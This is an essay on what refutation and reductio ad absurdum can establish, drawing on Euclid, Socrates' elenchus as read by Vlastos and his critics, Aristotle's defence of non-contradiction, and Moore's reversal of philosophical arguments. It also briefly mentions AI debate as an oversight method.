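# Whether refutation can establish a claim or only expose error

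## What refutation is and the three things it might show

A refutation is an argument against a claim, called the thesis, that derives an unacceptable result from it. To reach that result, the critic combines the thesis with auxiliary premises, which are other claims the opponent accepts. Philosophers, mathematicians, barristers and scientists regularly argue this way. People often agree that a refutation has succeeded but disagree about what its success entitles them to believe.

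Suppose somebody broke into a shop at half past eight one evening. The police suspect Mara, who lives round the corner from it. Mara tells them that she was at her sister's house, in another town, until nine o'clock. She also remembers saying hello to a neighbour on her own doorstep at ten past nine. A detective looks up the trains and finds that the fastest one takes forty minutes from door to door. That makes three statements:

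- A. Mara stayed at her sister's house until nine o'clock.
- B. Mara was at her own front door at ten past nine.
- C. Nobody can get from one house to the other in less than forty minutes.

Given A and C, Mara cannot have reached home before twenty to ten. B has her there half an hour earlier.

At the least, the detective can conclude with certainty that A, B and C are not all true. Three statements, each true or false, make eight combinations, and the argument rules out only one. A is still true in three of the remaining seven. For example, the neighbour's clock may have been slow, which would make B false. Or the two towns may lie on different branch lines, so that a friend with a car could have driven Mara across in ten minutes, which would make C false.

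A stronger conclusion is that A is false and Mara did not stay until nine. To reach this conclusion, the detective has to add the premises that B and C are true, and cannot be more confident that the alibi is false than the evidence for B and C allows.

The conclusion that Mara broke into the shop is stronger still. It does not follow from the refutation of her alibi, though many people would draw it. If Mara left her sister's at 8:25 and got home at 9:05, then A is false, B and C are true, and she was on a train at 8:30.

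Courts have a standard warning against this mistake. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Alibi* contains a suggested direction for judges in the Australian state of New South Wales to give to juries. Under it, the prosecution has to remove any reasonable possibility that the accused was elsewhere. Even if it does, jurors "must not assume that because the alibi fails that the accused is guilty", and must still find the case proved on the evidence as a whole. Innocent people do give false alibis, sometimes to bolster a true defence (*Regina v Lesley*, an English appeal case from 1996).

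### The form of the argument

The detective's reasoning follows a pattern called reductio ad absurdum, Latin for "reduction to absurdity", or reductio for short: assume a claim, derive something absurd from it, and conclude that the claim is false. With A for the thesis and B and C for the auxiliary premises, it runs:

1. Assume A.
2. Take B and C as given.
3. Derive an absurdity from the three together: A, B, C ⊢ ⊥.
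4. Conclude that A is false: B, C ⊢ ¬A.

The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left, ⊥ stands for an absurdity, and ¬ means "not". The last line still has B and C as premises, so the result is "therefore not-A, given B and C", although people usually report it as "therefore not-A". The conclusion is only as reliable as those premises.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes three kinds of absurd consequence: those that contradict themselves, those that are simply false, and those that are only implausible or odd. Self-contradiction is the strict case. Mara's statements belong there, since together they imply that she both was and was not at her front door at ten past nine.

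The classic description of the method comes from Proclus, a fifth-century Greek philosopher, in a commentary on Euclid's *Elements*. In his account, the reasoner assumes the contradictory, or plain denial, of the proposition to be proved, then works forward until reaching something admittedly absurd. This destroys the assumption and so confirms the original proposition.

Proclus was discussing Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that the sides are unequal. He marks off a length equal to the shorter side on the longer one, then joins the mark to the opposite corner to make a smaller triangle inside the first. An earlier theorem then implies that the two triangles are equal. But a whole is greater than its part, so the sides must be equal.

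Mara's detective and Euclid argue in the same form, but hardly anyone would put the same trust in their results, because their auxiliary premises differ. Euclid relies on a theorem he has already proved and on the principle that wholes are greater than parts, whereas the detective relies on a neighbour's clock and a railway timetable. The detective is also attacking something that Mara said, and may have no rival account to offer, while Euclid chooses his hypothesis in order to refute it and so prove its opposite.

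Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*, a study of sham arguments, defines refutation as reasoning to the contradictory of a given conclusion. On that definition, refuting a thesis requires proving its denial. In everyday usage, refutation can also mean merely showing that a speaker's beliefs conflict, which is arguably all Socrates achieved when he cross-examined the citizens of Athens.

### Two gaps in the last stage

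Reaching the absurdity is often the easy part. The step from there to not-A has two gaps in it.

The first of them is the culprit problem, which is how to decide which premise to reject once a set of premises has led to absurdity. The derivation doesn't determine this. From A, B, C ⊢ ⊥ one may pass to B, C ⊢ ¬A, but equally to A, C ⊢ ¬B or to A, B ⊢ ¬C. Mara could accept every step of the detective's reasoning and reply that the neighbour must have had the time wrong. Critics blame the thesis because they are surer of the auxiliary premises. They often have good grounds to be, as Euclid did, but those grounds come from outside the reductio.

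Aristotle described a cruder way of blaming the wrong premise, in which the thesis plays no part in the absurdity. His example is an argument meant to show that the soul and life are different things. Coming-to-be is the contrary of perishing. Death is a form of perishing, and its contrary is life, so life must be a form of coming-to-be. That is impossible, so the arguer concludes that the soul is not the same as life. As Aristotle observed, the auxiliary premises produce the impossibility whether or not anyone identifies life with the soul. One can check for this error by removing the thesis and seeing whether the absurdity remains. Mara's case passes this check, because B and C are compatible without A. But passing shows only that A contributes to the conflict, and B and C contribute to it as well.

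The other gap exists even when there is no doubt about which claim has to be given up. Suppose the neighbour has a dated photograph and the timetable is correct, so that A has to go. A person can give up A without accepting its denial, and simply have no opinion on the matter. A reductio goes from giving up a claim to accepting its denial in a single step. A final-year physics student, talking to researchers about proofs of this kind, called this step "an act of faith", which will do as a name for the gap. It bothered the student that the argument deals throughout with what is not the case and never directly with what it is supposed to prove. Euclid's proof, for example, is entirely about unequal sides.

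The move from refuting A to asserting its opposite depends on A and not-A being the only two possibilities. It also depends on not-A surviving the same treatment, which a reductio does not test. Kant's antinomies are the famous case where neither side seems to survive. Kant set "the world has a beginning in time" against "the world has no beginning in time" and gave what looks like a refutation of each. If the same auxiliary premises, B and C, yield both not-A and not-not-A, then B and C are inconsistent with each other and the refutations show nothing about A. Kant himself put the fault in roughly the same place, blaming an assumption that both sides shared. Most mathematicians make the move without hesitation, but the intuitionists, a minority school, reject it when the refuted claim is itself negative.

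### Contradictories and contraries

"The opposite" of a claim can mean two different things, and a refutation supports one much more strongly than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the distinction to Aristotle. Two claims are contradictories when one simply denies the other, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". They cannot both be true, and in classical logic they cannot both be false, so exactly one is true.

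Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* gives the pair "all planets are gas giants" and "no planets are gas giants". Both are false, since Jupiter is a gas giant and the Earth is not. Pointing to the Earth completely refutes the first claim, but it shows only that not all planets are gas giants. Someone who had heard only those two positions defended might well infer, mistakenly, that none are.

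The contradictory of Mara's alibi is that she did not stay at her sister's until nine. That is true whether she was in the shop at half past eight, on the train or in a pub. The claim that she was in the shop is a contrary of the alibi. It is stronger than the contradictory, because it implies the contradictory but is not implied by it. If the detective refutes the alibi, that shows Mara did not stay at her sister's until nine, but placing her in the shop takes further evidence.

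Some pairs of statements look like contradictories but are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false if Socrates does not exist, though they seem to leave no other possibility. Even an affirmation and a denial may not contradict each other if they concern different respects or different times. Showing that two is both double and not double refutes nothing because, as Aristotle remarked in his work on sham refutations, two is double of one and not of three.

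### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

In all of these cases the critic attacks a claim. Very often, though, a critic refutes only an argument for a claim, and the claim may still be true.

Aristotle showed in *Prior Analytics* that a valid argument with false premises can have a true conclusion. If every man is a stone and every stone is an animal, then every man is an animal. Both premises are false, but the reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true. Valid reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a false conclusion always means that at least one premise is false. Reductio depends on this. But we cannot infer from a false premise whether the conclusion is true.

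An argument can also have faulty reasoning even when its premises are true. Aristotle gave the example of people who see wet ground and conclude that it has rained, because rain makes the ground wet. This is a fallacy, since someone may have emptied a bucket, but it may still have rained. Rejecting a conclusion because someone has argued for it badly is a mistake that logicians call the argument from fallacy.

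Suppose a prosecutor argues that Mara is guilty because she gave a false alibi and only guilty people give false alibis. Defence counsel will easily show that the second premise is false. Mara may still be guilty, and other evidence, such as her fingerprints on the till, may show it. A juror who concluded that counsel had proved her innocent would be confusing the refutation of an argument for her guilt with proof of her innocence.

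*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a less able judge picks the winner. The judge is a human or, in versions such as those tested in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The judge often cannot check the answer directly, and so has to work out whether the losing side had a bad argument or a false answer, and whether either is a reason to believe the winner.

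## From an inconsistent set of beliefs to one false belief: the Socratic elenchus

Socrates, who lived in Athens in the fifth century BC, wrote nothing. Most of what we know about his way of arguing comes from the dialogues of his younger follower Plato. In the early dialogues, Socrates questions people about courage, piety or justice until their own admissions conflict with their thesis. Scholars call this refutation by cross-examination the elenchus, from a Greek word for testing or refuting.

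Mara's detective took the train times from a timetable, but Socrates gets all his premises from the person he is refuting. This makes the result hard for that person to dismiss. Conceding a premise does not make it true, yet Socrates often goes on to say that the thesis is false.

### The standard elenchus

The modern debate began with "The Socratic Elenchus", a 1983 article by the classical scholar Gregory Vlastos. *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of the scholarship that followed, sets out his account of the standard case in five steps:

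1. The answerer asserts a thesis, p, as his own opinion. Socrates thinks it false.
2. Socrates gets the answerer to agree to further premises, q, r and perhaps others.
3. Socrates argues from these premises and gives no argument for them.
4. He shows, and the answerer agrees, that together they entail not-p.
5. He claims to have proved that not-p is true and p false.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks the young man of that name what sound-mindedness is. (Other translators call this virtue temperance or self-control.) Charmides says that it is restraint, and soon agrees to two more statements, which gives:

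- p. Sound-mindedness is restraint.
- q. Sound-mindedness is always a fine thing.
- r. Restraint is not always a fine thing.

If sound-mindedness and restraint were the same thing, one could not always be fine while the other sometimes was not. So q and r entail not-p, and Charmides drops p. But he had two other ways of becoming consistent:

| Charmides gives up | He keeps | What he then believes |
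|---|---|---|
| p | q and r | Sound-mindedness is always fine and restraint is not, so they are different things |
| q | p and r | Sound-mindedness is restraint, and it is not always fine |
| r | p and q | Sound-mindedness is restraint, and it is always fine |

Giving up q means accepting that a virtue can be out of place, as people now say of loyalty or caution. Giving up r is harder, because Socrates has supported it with examples showing that in wrestling, running and learning, a quick and vigorous performance is finer than a slow and quiet one. But Charmides could still answer that restraint in a wrestler is not the same as slowness. The derivation gives no reason to prefer the first row of the table to the others.

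Vlastos distinguished the standard elenchus from an indirect one, in which the thesis serves as a premise in its own refutation. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Socrates examines the idea that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one has borrowed. If that were right, it would be just to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad, which nobody believes. This is the reductio pattern, and it leaves the answerer with the same choice of what to give up.

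Vlastos called the gap between the fourth step and the fifth "the problem of the elenchus". It is the culprit problem in a case where the answerer has accepted every statement that might be false. Socrates sometimes shows that he sees it. In the *Protagoras*, he gets the sophist Protagoras to agree that each thing has only one contrary and that wisdom is distinct from temperance, then argues that the two statements clash and asks which to give up. Potter (1993) points out in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that Socrates then rejects the second without having shown that it is the false one. He does much the same to Euthyphro, a religious expert who defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods. When Euthyphro accepts ideas that contradict this definition, Socrates declares the definition false and asks for another. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates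 (469–399 BC)* (1998), he does not usually seem to consider that the additional ideas might be the faulty ones.

### The refutation of Polus

Socrates makes his boldest claim for the method in Plato's *Gorgias*. His opponent is Polus, a young enthusiast for rhetoric, who holds that it is worse to suffer wrong than to do it, and that everyone agrees. Socrates replies that Polus himself believes the opposite, and says he can prove it with Polus as his only witness.

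Polus draws a distinction at the outset. Doing wrong, he says, is not worse than suffering it, but it is fouler. (Other translations have "more shameful"; the Greek word also means "uglier".) Socrates then argues:

1. If one thing is fouler than another, it exceeds the other in pain, in evil or in both.
2. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it.
3. So doing wrong exceeds suffering it in pain, in evil or in both.
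4. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing wrong exceeds suffering it in evil, which means that it is worse.

Polus agrees to every step. He concedes that "by this argument at least" nobody would choose the greater evil, and Socrates replies that he himself spoke the truth about what everyone would choose. Socrates then argues that just punishment is good for the person punished. He reasons that what is just is fine, that what is fine is either pleasant or beneficial, and that punishment benefits the wrongdoer by making his soul less unjust. A tyrant who gets away with his crimes is therefore more wretched than one who is punished for them. Socrates asks whether he has not proved that what he said was true, and Polus answers, "Apparently."

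Socrates has shown that Polus cannot keep all his beliefs. Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, notes that Polus could regain consistency by giving up belief 1, 2 or 4 instead of his original thesis.

Callicles, who takes over the argument from Polus, thinks Polus went wrong by admitting 2, and that he did so because he was ashamed to say what he thought. According to Callicles, doing wrong is fouler only by convention. By nature, whatever is worse is also fouler, and suffering wrong is worse. Roberts shows that if "fouler" means fouler by nature in the first premise and fouler by convention in the second, 3 no longer follows, so Polus can accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Roberts doubts that Polus had this distinction in mind, but Polus could have drawn it.

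To my reader who has never met the dialogue, premise 1 may look the weakest.

Polus began by denying that foul things and evil things are the same. He then congratulates Socrates on defining the foul as whatever is painful or evil, though this definition takes back most of his denial. He could have said that an act can also be foul for another reason, such as breaking faith with other people. Step 5 reaches evil by ruling out pain, so it depends on pain and evil being the only things that make an act foul.

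Socrates also slips over whose pain counts. He introduces his standard by saying that beautiful bodies are beautiful because they are useful or because they delight the beholder. By that standard, a foul act should be one that pains the people who see it. But in premise 4 he asks only whether wrongdoers are in more pain than their victims, leaving out the onlookers. Polus could have replied that the sight of a villain prospering upsets people more than the sight of an innocent person suffering. Vlastos argued in an earlier article, "Was Polus Refuted?", that Socrates' argument is invalid, but other scholars have since defended it.

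If Callicles is right about the shame, Socrates has achieved even less than he appears to. If Polus privately thought that suffering wrong was both worse and fouler, his real beliefs were consistent all along, and Socrates exposed a conflict only between things Polus was willing to say in company. *Shame as a Tool for Persuasion in Plato's Gorgias* (2009) notes that if shame tends to produce insincere answers, Socrates' questioning cannot serve his larger purpose of reforming people's morals. Socrates half concedes Callicles' charge, telling him that Gorgias and Polus both contradicted themselves out of modesty.

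Soon after claiming his proof, Socrates describes it more cautiously. He further concludes that a wrongdoer should use rhetoric to accuse himself, which Polus calls extraordinary, though he admits that it may agree with what went before. Socrates replies that "either that must be upset, or this necessarily follows". This is accurate, and it leaves Polus free to reject part of the earlier argument.

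### Vlastos's solution

Vlastos thought that Socrates relied on two assumptions about moral belief, from which a third claim follows:

- A. Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- B. Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.
- C. All of Socrates' moral beliefs are true.

The inference is itself a reductio. If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by A he would also have true beliefs entailing that it was false. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, which contradicts B, so he has no false moral beliefs. Since he accepts the premises he puts to other people, those premises are true and the thesis they contradict is false.

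A also applies if Charmides tries to save his definition by giving up q. He still has other true beliefs that entail the negation of the definition, and Socrates can start again from those. This would explain why Socrates is so confident in the *Gorgias*, where he warns Callicles that he will be at odds with himself all his life unless he can refute the doctrine about wrongdoing.

Socrates never argues for A, the assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. On Vlastos's reading, he believed it because it had always held in his experience. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected in 1984 that experience could not have shown him this. If, in each of a hundred conversations, someone asserted a thesis that Socrates thought false and then accepted premises that conflicted with it, that would be good evidence that people who disagree with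 Socrates tend to have inconsistent beliefs. But to count it as evidence for A, he would have to know that the theses were false and the premises true, and he needed A to establish that. An admirer of tyrants could treat the same conversations as evidence that people who rightly see advantages in injustice also have false beliefs that conflict with this view.

B is better supported, because a man who has argued for years without anyone catching him in a contradiction has some evidence that his beliefs are consistent. But Potter observes that Socrates could have gathered this evidence only by using the elenchus, so it cannot have justified him when he began.

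Potter also shows that A requires some true beliefs to be impossible to give up, or at least requires that people never give up enough of them to make a false belief consistent with the rest. Suppose somebody has a false belief and only one true belief that conflicts with it. People can change their minds about anything, so this person might give up the true belief and end with a consistent set that contains the false one, but A implies that this never happens.

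The inference to C also has a gap, which Brickhouse and Smith found. The true beliefs posited in A need not be moral, while B covers only the consistency of Socrates' moral beliefs with each other. A false moral belief could therefore conflict with a belief of his about, say, what people feel, without violating B. Extending B to every belief that Socrates uses in argument would close the gap, but Brickhouse and Smith found no good evidence in Plato that he claimed so much. Ronald Polansky made the simpler point that C would not guarantee the truth of the premises, since many of them are not moral. Premise 4 in the argument with Polus, about who is in more pain, seems to be one of these.

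### Reasons to trust the premises

Richard Kraut, replying to Vlastos in the same volume, denied that there was a problem to solve. Every argument has premises for which it gives no argument, so if that disqualified a proof, there would be no proofs. Socrates thought he had proved his conclusions because he thought his premises were true, and many of them, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites, are compelling without further argument. Kraut also did not believe that Socrates held A. Socrates had a limited number of arguments, and it would have been arrogant of him to suppose that he could find another one every time an opponent changed premises.

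Kraut is surely right that lack of a supporting argument does not make a premise doubtful. Euclid also leaves some premises unproved. But on this view the elenchus shows a thesis false only when the premises are more credible than the thesis, and that has to be checked case by case. Charmides has several examples that favour r, while Polus gets a few examples of beautiful things and a definition he accepts on the spot. In a 1998 article Adams emphasised this kind of evidence, which comes up within the conversation. It can justify Socrates in drawing a conclusion and still leave him ready to hear more, as when he tells Crito that objections will be in vain but that he should speak if he has any.

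In a reply to Kraut, Vlastos conceded the main point, that there was no evidence for A outside the *Gorgias*. In the dialogues he took to be earlier, Socrates chooses premises so reasonable, and so well entrenched in the other person's thinking, that he sees no serious risk of the person taking them back, and Vlastos noted that they never do. This describes the answerers' behaviour well, but people may hold on to a false premise as firmly as a true one. Vlastos now called A Plato's gift to Socrates, and thought that Plato soon lost faith in it and dropped the elenchus in three later dialogues. This account requires the dialogues to have been written in a particular order, which a 1989 chronology based purely on Plato's style contradicts, according to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Vlastos, Socratic Studies* (1994).

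In 1991, Brickhouse and Smith offered their own positive account, in which a long series of conversations matters more than any single one. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, they suggested that cross-examination reveals which beliefs a person holds most deeply, and that people give up the ones they hold less deeply. Socrates had found that those who set out to defend views contrary to his always yielded in the end. His own beliefs had survived every test, and they fitted what other people deeply believed. He also thought that a god had approved of his mission.

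Repeated testing can strengthen the case against p. If p conflicts with one set of admissions, any of them may be at fault, but if it conflicts with many independent sets, a defender of p has to explain away all of them. Still, Brickhouse and Smith saw a danger in relying on people's deepest moral beliefs, since someone whose deepest beliefs were wrong would come out of the examination worse than before. A belief may also survive because the arguments against it were weak, as Potter remarks of such tests in general. Socrates talked mostly to Greek men of his own time, so an error that they all shared would have passed every examination.

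Polansky suggested that Socrates' premises draw support from being reputable opinions, meaning those that most people, or the wise, accept. The historian Xenophon, who knew Socrates, says that Socrates argued from the most generally accepted opinions. Vlastos had objected that Socrates could not have reached such unpopular conclusions from popular premises. Polansky answered that ordinary premises can have very unusual consequences, and gave the refutation of Polus as an example.

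The same example is a problem for the proposal. Socrates says that most people agree that doing wrong is fouler, but he also tells Polus, "you have the assent of every one else except myself". The thesis under attack is therefore at least as popular as the premise, so we cannot decide which to reject by counting supporters. Polansky could reply that the opinions of the wise matter more than those of the crowd, but then we would have to know who is wise about injustice, which is much of what Socrates and Polus disagree about.

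*The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), a dissertation, argues that the conversation itself gives the auxiliary premises a support that the thesis lacks. Socrates and the answerer disagree about the thesis but agree about the premises. If both are sincere and want the truth, each has checked his judgement of the premises against the other's. This seems right, but the support is limited because only two people agree, one of them chose all the questions, and in Polus's case the sincerity is in dispute.

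### Refuting a claim to knowledge

Hugh Benson accepts the limit that these proposals try to overcome. In *Socratic Method*, Benson (2009) holds that a single elenchus establishes only that the conjunction of p, q, r and the rest is false. Any refutation would take this form, he says, so the form is not the problem. To show that the thesis is false, Socrates would need premises more credible than the thesis, and would have to recognise that they were. But he requires only that the answerer believe a premise and be aware of believing it, and he requires the same of the thesis, so for Socrates the premises and the thesis are equally credible.

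On this view, Socrates can conclude that the answerer lacks the knowledge he claims. Benson takes Socrates to assume that anyone who knows what courage is has consistent beliefs about it. Laches, an Athenian general, has inconsistent beliefs about courage, so he does not know what it is. This conclusion is about Laches rather than about courage, so Socrates can reach it without knowing which of Laches' beliefs is false.

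This fits the story Socrates tells at his trial. The oracle at Delphi had declared that nobody was wiser than he was, so he questioned people with a reputation for wisdom and found that they did not know what they thought they knew. Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates in these dialogues, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that he examines. None of the 21 turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant.

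It fits the *Gorgias* less well, since Socrates says there that he has proved a doctrine true. In an earlier article, Benson called that dialogue untypical and suggested that Socrates may have reached his firm moral opinions by other kinds of argument. Many scholars now doubt that Socrates has a single method. O'Connor, reviewing the 2002 essay collection *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, reports that its contributors answer no. The logical point doesn't depend on a single method, because it applies wherever Socrates infers from a conflict among beliefs that a particular one is false.

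One may also question the assumption about knowledge. A historian who has contradictory beliefs about one battle may still know a great deal about the war. If knowing what courage is requires a complete and expert understanding of it, then one contradiction is enough to show that Laches lacks that understanding, but not that everything he believes about courage falls short of knowledge. Benson's conclusion holds because Socrates sets such a high standard for wisdom.

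### Consistency as a route to truth

Even if no single refutation identifies the false belief, a person who keeps removing contradictions might get closer to the truth over time. The American philosopher Donald Davidson defended this idea, but he also stated the case against it in *Plato's Philosopher*, where he wrote that making our beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge".

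Suppose that exactly one of Charmides' three beliefs is false, and that he drops one at random. Dropping any of them makes him consistent, but he has only a one in three chance of dropping the false one. Otherwise he gives up a true belief, keeps the false one, and is worse off than before Socrates questioned him. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the remaining beliefs are true. Brickhouse and Smith gave the example of someone who believes that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that Socrates can fly. These beliefs are consistent, but the second is false.

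Davidson nevertheless thought that Plato, late in life, returned to the elenchus with renewed confidence that it could "arrive at truth by way of consistency". Davidson was sympathetic to this view because of his own work on language. To understand what other people believe, we have to connect their words with the things in the world that prompt them, and Davidson argued that this is possible only if most of their beliefs are true. If someone seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have misunderstood them.

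Suppose that p conflicts with five pairs of Charmides' other beliefs, and that no belief belongs to more than one pair. If p is true, each pair contains at least one false belief, so he has at least five, whereas if p is false, it may be his only false belief. If most of his beliefs are true, then, the better guess is usually that p is false. Davidson's assumption that most beliefs are true is weaker than Vlastos's assumption A, that every false moral belief conflicts with other beliefs its holder has, and so is easier to believe.

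Davidson's argument also establishes less, because most of a person's beliefs can be true while any one of them, including the one at issue, is false. A false belief with few connections to the others may never conflict with them. The argument is strongest for beliefs about things like rain and trees, where we can plainly see what prompts our words. It is much less clear that it shows Polus's or Socrates's opinions about injustice to be mostly true.

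### Aristotle and the premise nobody can take back

All these difficulties arise because the answerer can withdraw an admission. In the fourth book of his *Metaphysics*, Aristotle tried to refute an opponent using a premise that he could not withdraw without falling silent. The opponent denied the principle that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect (the principle of non-contradiction).

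Aristotle thought no one could prove this principle in the ordinary way, because a proof starts from something better known than its conclusion, and he held that nothing is better known than this principle. Demanding a proof of everything leads to an infinite regress. But he thought one could demonstrate the principle "by way of refutation", as long as the opponent says something. An opponent who refuses to say anything offers no position to argue with, and Aristotle compares such a person to a plant.

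He does not ask the opponent to assert that something is or is not the case, because the opponent could complain that this begged the question. He asks only for a word that means something, both to the speaker and to others. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The opponent says "human" and means something definite by it, for example "two-footed animal".
2. If that is what the word means, then anything that is human must be a two-footed animal.
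3. What must be a two-footed animal cannot also fail to be one.
4. So the same thing cannot be human and not human at once.

If a word has several meanings, each can be given a word of its own. If it had endlessly many, it would mean nothing in particular, and conversation would be impossible. Aristotle thinks he has not begged the question, because the opponent supplies the starting point simply by taking part in the conversation. Unlike Charmides, who could have taken back q and carried on talking, this opponent cannot take back the claim to mean something and still deny anything.

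Even if every spoken denial of the principle defeats itself, the principle may still be false. For example, anyone who says "no one is speaking" is wrong, but "someone is speaking" is false when everyone is silent. We therefore need a further premise to get from what happens when someone utters a denial to how things are when nobody is talking.

A defender of Aristotle can reply that the comparison is unfair. We can describe the silent room without contradicting ourselves, but to describe a world in which the principle fails, we need words that mean something and rule something out. Even suspecting that the principle is undeniable yet false seems to depend on "false" excluding "true". So the principle governs thought as well as speech, and no one can doubt it without relying on it. This is a strong reply, but it still establishes only a limit on what anyone can coherently think. It also relies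 on step 3, and someone who really accepted contradictions might both grant and deny that step.

The argument also establishes less than the principle that no statement is both true and false. It establishes only that "human" must exclude some things if it is to mean something. Some modern logicians, including Graham Priest, think that a few statements are both true and false, such as "this sentence is false", and they have no trouble making themselves understood about humans. Aristotle's refutation works very well against someone who says that every contradiction is true, but not against someone who accepts only a handful, because that person can mean something by a word without giving those up.

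Aristotle adds that people's behaviour shows they accept the principle of non-contradiction, even if they deny it. A man who claims to think that everything both is and is not so still walks to Megara when he means to go there, and does not walk into a well on the way. This is good evidence of what the man believes, but Aristotle did not rest the truth of the principle on his opponent's beliefs. He had already called it the most certain of all principles, one about which nobody could be mistaken, and he used the refutation to answer people who said they rejected it.

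## How bad a consequence must be to refute a view

Aristotle tried to leave his opponent no choice except to concede or fall silent. Few refutations are that forceful. A defender can usually agree that the consequence follows from the thesis and accept both. How reasonable this is depends on what is wrong with the consequence.

### Four grades of absurdity

A refutation can show that a view has morally repugnant consequences, as well as contradictory, false or implausible ones. Jansen (2007), in *Refuting a Standpoint by Appealing to Its Outcomes*, calls a reductio strong if it exposes a contradiction in an opponent's position, and weak if it leads only to a conflict with generally held opinions about facts or norms.

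The worst consequence a view can have is a contradiction. Suppose a philosopher holds that the mind is not physical but moves the body, and grants that only a physical thing can affect a physical thing. It follows that the mind is physical, which contradicts the philosopher's view. The philosopher has to give something up, but it could be the premise about physical causes. A thesis must be rejected whatever else one believes only if it contradicts itself without auxiliary premises.

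The next kind of consequence is a known falsehood. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that if virtue could be taught, good men would have taught it to their sons, yet great Athenians such as Pericles failed to. If the sons' failings are common knowledge, someone who thinks virtue can be taught has no hope of denying them. It would be better to reject an auxiliary premise by saying that Pericles never tried to teach his sons virtue, or that they were bad pupils.

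A consequence may also be implausible, meaning that most people disbelieve it but cannot show that it is false. A merely improbable consequence, by contrast, weakens a thesis by degrees. Jansen reports an example of an implausible consequence from the logician John Woods: all human actions are natural events, all natural events have causes, and a free action would have no cause, so there are no free actions. Both sides agree that the argument is valid, but determinists accept the conclusion as a surprising truth, while their opponents think it false and reject a premise.

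Finally, a consequence may be morally repugnant. If a grocer's sign forbids animals under any condition, it implies that a blind customer who depends on a guide dog may never go in. The grocer can hardly defend that, but can add "except guide dogs" and keep the rest of the rule. A counterexample often forces the defender of a general claim only to narrow it, not to abandon it.

A consequence in any of the last three grades yields a contradiction once we add the premise that it is false. The grade measures how secure that premise is. Moral consequences come last because no observation can settle them, although most of us are more certain that torturing children for fun is wrong than we are of many things we read in the newspaper.

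### What a view implies and what adopting it would cause

Lawyers sometimes oppose a new kind of claim by arguing that allowing it would flood the courts with similar claims. Jansen contrasts this with an argument against counting artificial insemination by a donor as adultery. If it were adultery, a woman could commit adultery with a donor who had already died. A court's decision would cause the flood, but the adultery with a dead man follows from the interpretation itself, whether or not any court adopts it.

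Only what a view implies bears on whether it is true, not the effects of accepting it. If people who came to believe a moral theory would use it to excuse cruelty, that might be a good reason not to teach it in schools, but the theory could still be correct. Such effects do matter when someone has to decide what to do, such as a judge deciding whether to allow a claim.

A genuine reductio can also involve causes. Jansen found a newspaper argument that humans and other meat-eaters must be innately friendly, because otherwise they would have eaten their offspring and died out long ago. This argument is about the effects of unfriendliness, but it bears on whether the claim is true because it derives a falsehood from them, that we died out, even if the biology is weak. The effects to leave out are the effects of people accepting a claim.

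An implied consequence can also be unwelcome without being false. Someone who rejects evolution because it would be horrible to descend from apes is right about what the theory implies, but has given no reason to think that we don't descend from them. According to the argumentation scholars van Eemeren and Garssen, fallacies of this kind look reasonable partly because they resemble reductio. Moral theories are easy to confuse with this case because their implications are themselves judgements about what is good or bad. If a theory implies that some dreadful state of affairs is good, the critic objects that this judgement is false, and that does count against the theory.

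### Moore's reversal

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made a habit of running other people's arguments backwards. Against philosophers who doubted the existence of an external world, he held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, gives the general pattern. Let R be a surprising philosophical thesis and M an ordinary belief that conflicts with it:

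| The philosopher | Moore |
|---|---|
| If R, then not M | If R, then not M |
| R | M |
| So not M | So not R |

Both arguments are valid and share a first premise, so we cannot use logic to decide which to accept. In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lycan gives the example of an idealist who argues that time is unreal. If time is unreal, Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But Moore remembers that he did, so he concludes that at least one of the idealist's premises is false, without having to find out which.

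For Lycan, even a deductively valid proof is only an invitation to compare plausibility. He finds Moore's claim about his breakfast far more plausible than an abstract premise such as the assumption that being past or future is a property an event has by itself. In his view, Moore is not being dogmatic, because Moore would let science overrule common sense, as it did when it showed that the Earth is neither flat nor motionless, but would not let an unsupported philosophical premise do so.

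We still need a way to decide, in Moore's words, "which of the two things it is rational to be most certain of". McPherson points out that feeling confident is not enough, since people in denial are often very confident. Confidence is still some evidence, because we tend to be surer of what we have better grounds for. He adds four indicators: whether people without philosophical training accept the surprising thesis, how much else we would have to stop believing, how well each claim fits our best examples of knowledge, and whether the ordinary belief has a debunking explanation, meaning one that would account for our holding it even if it were false.

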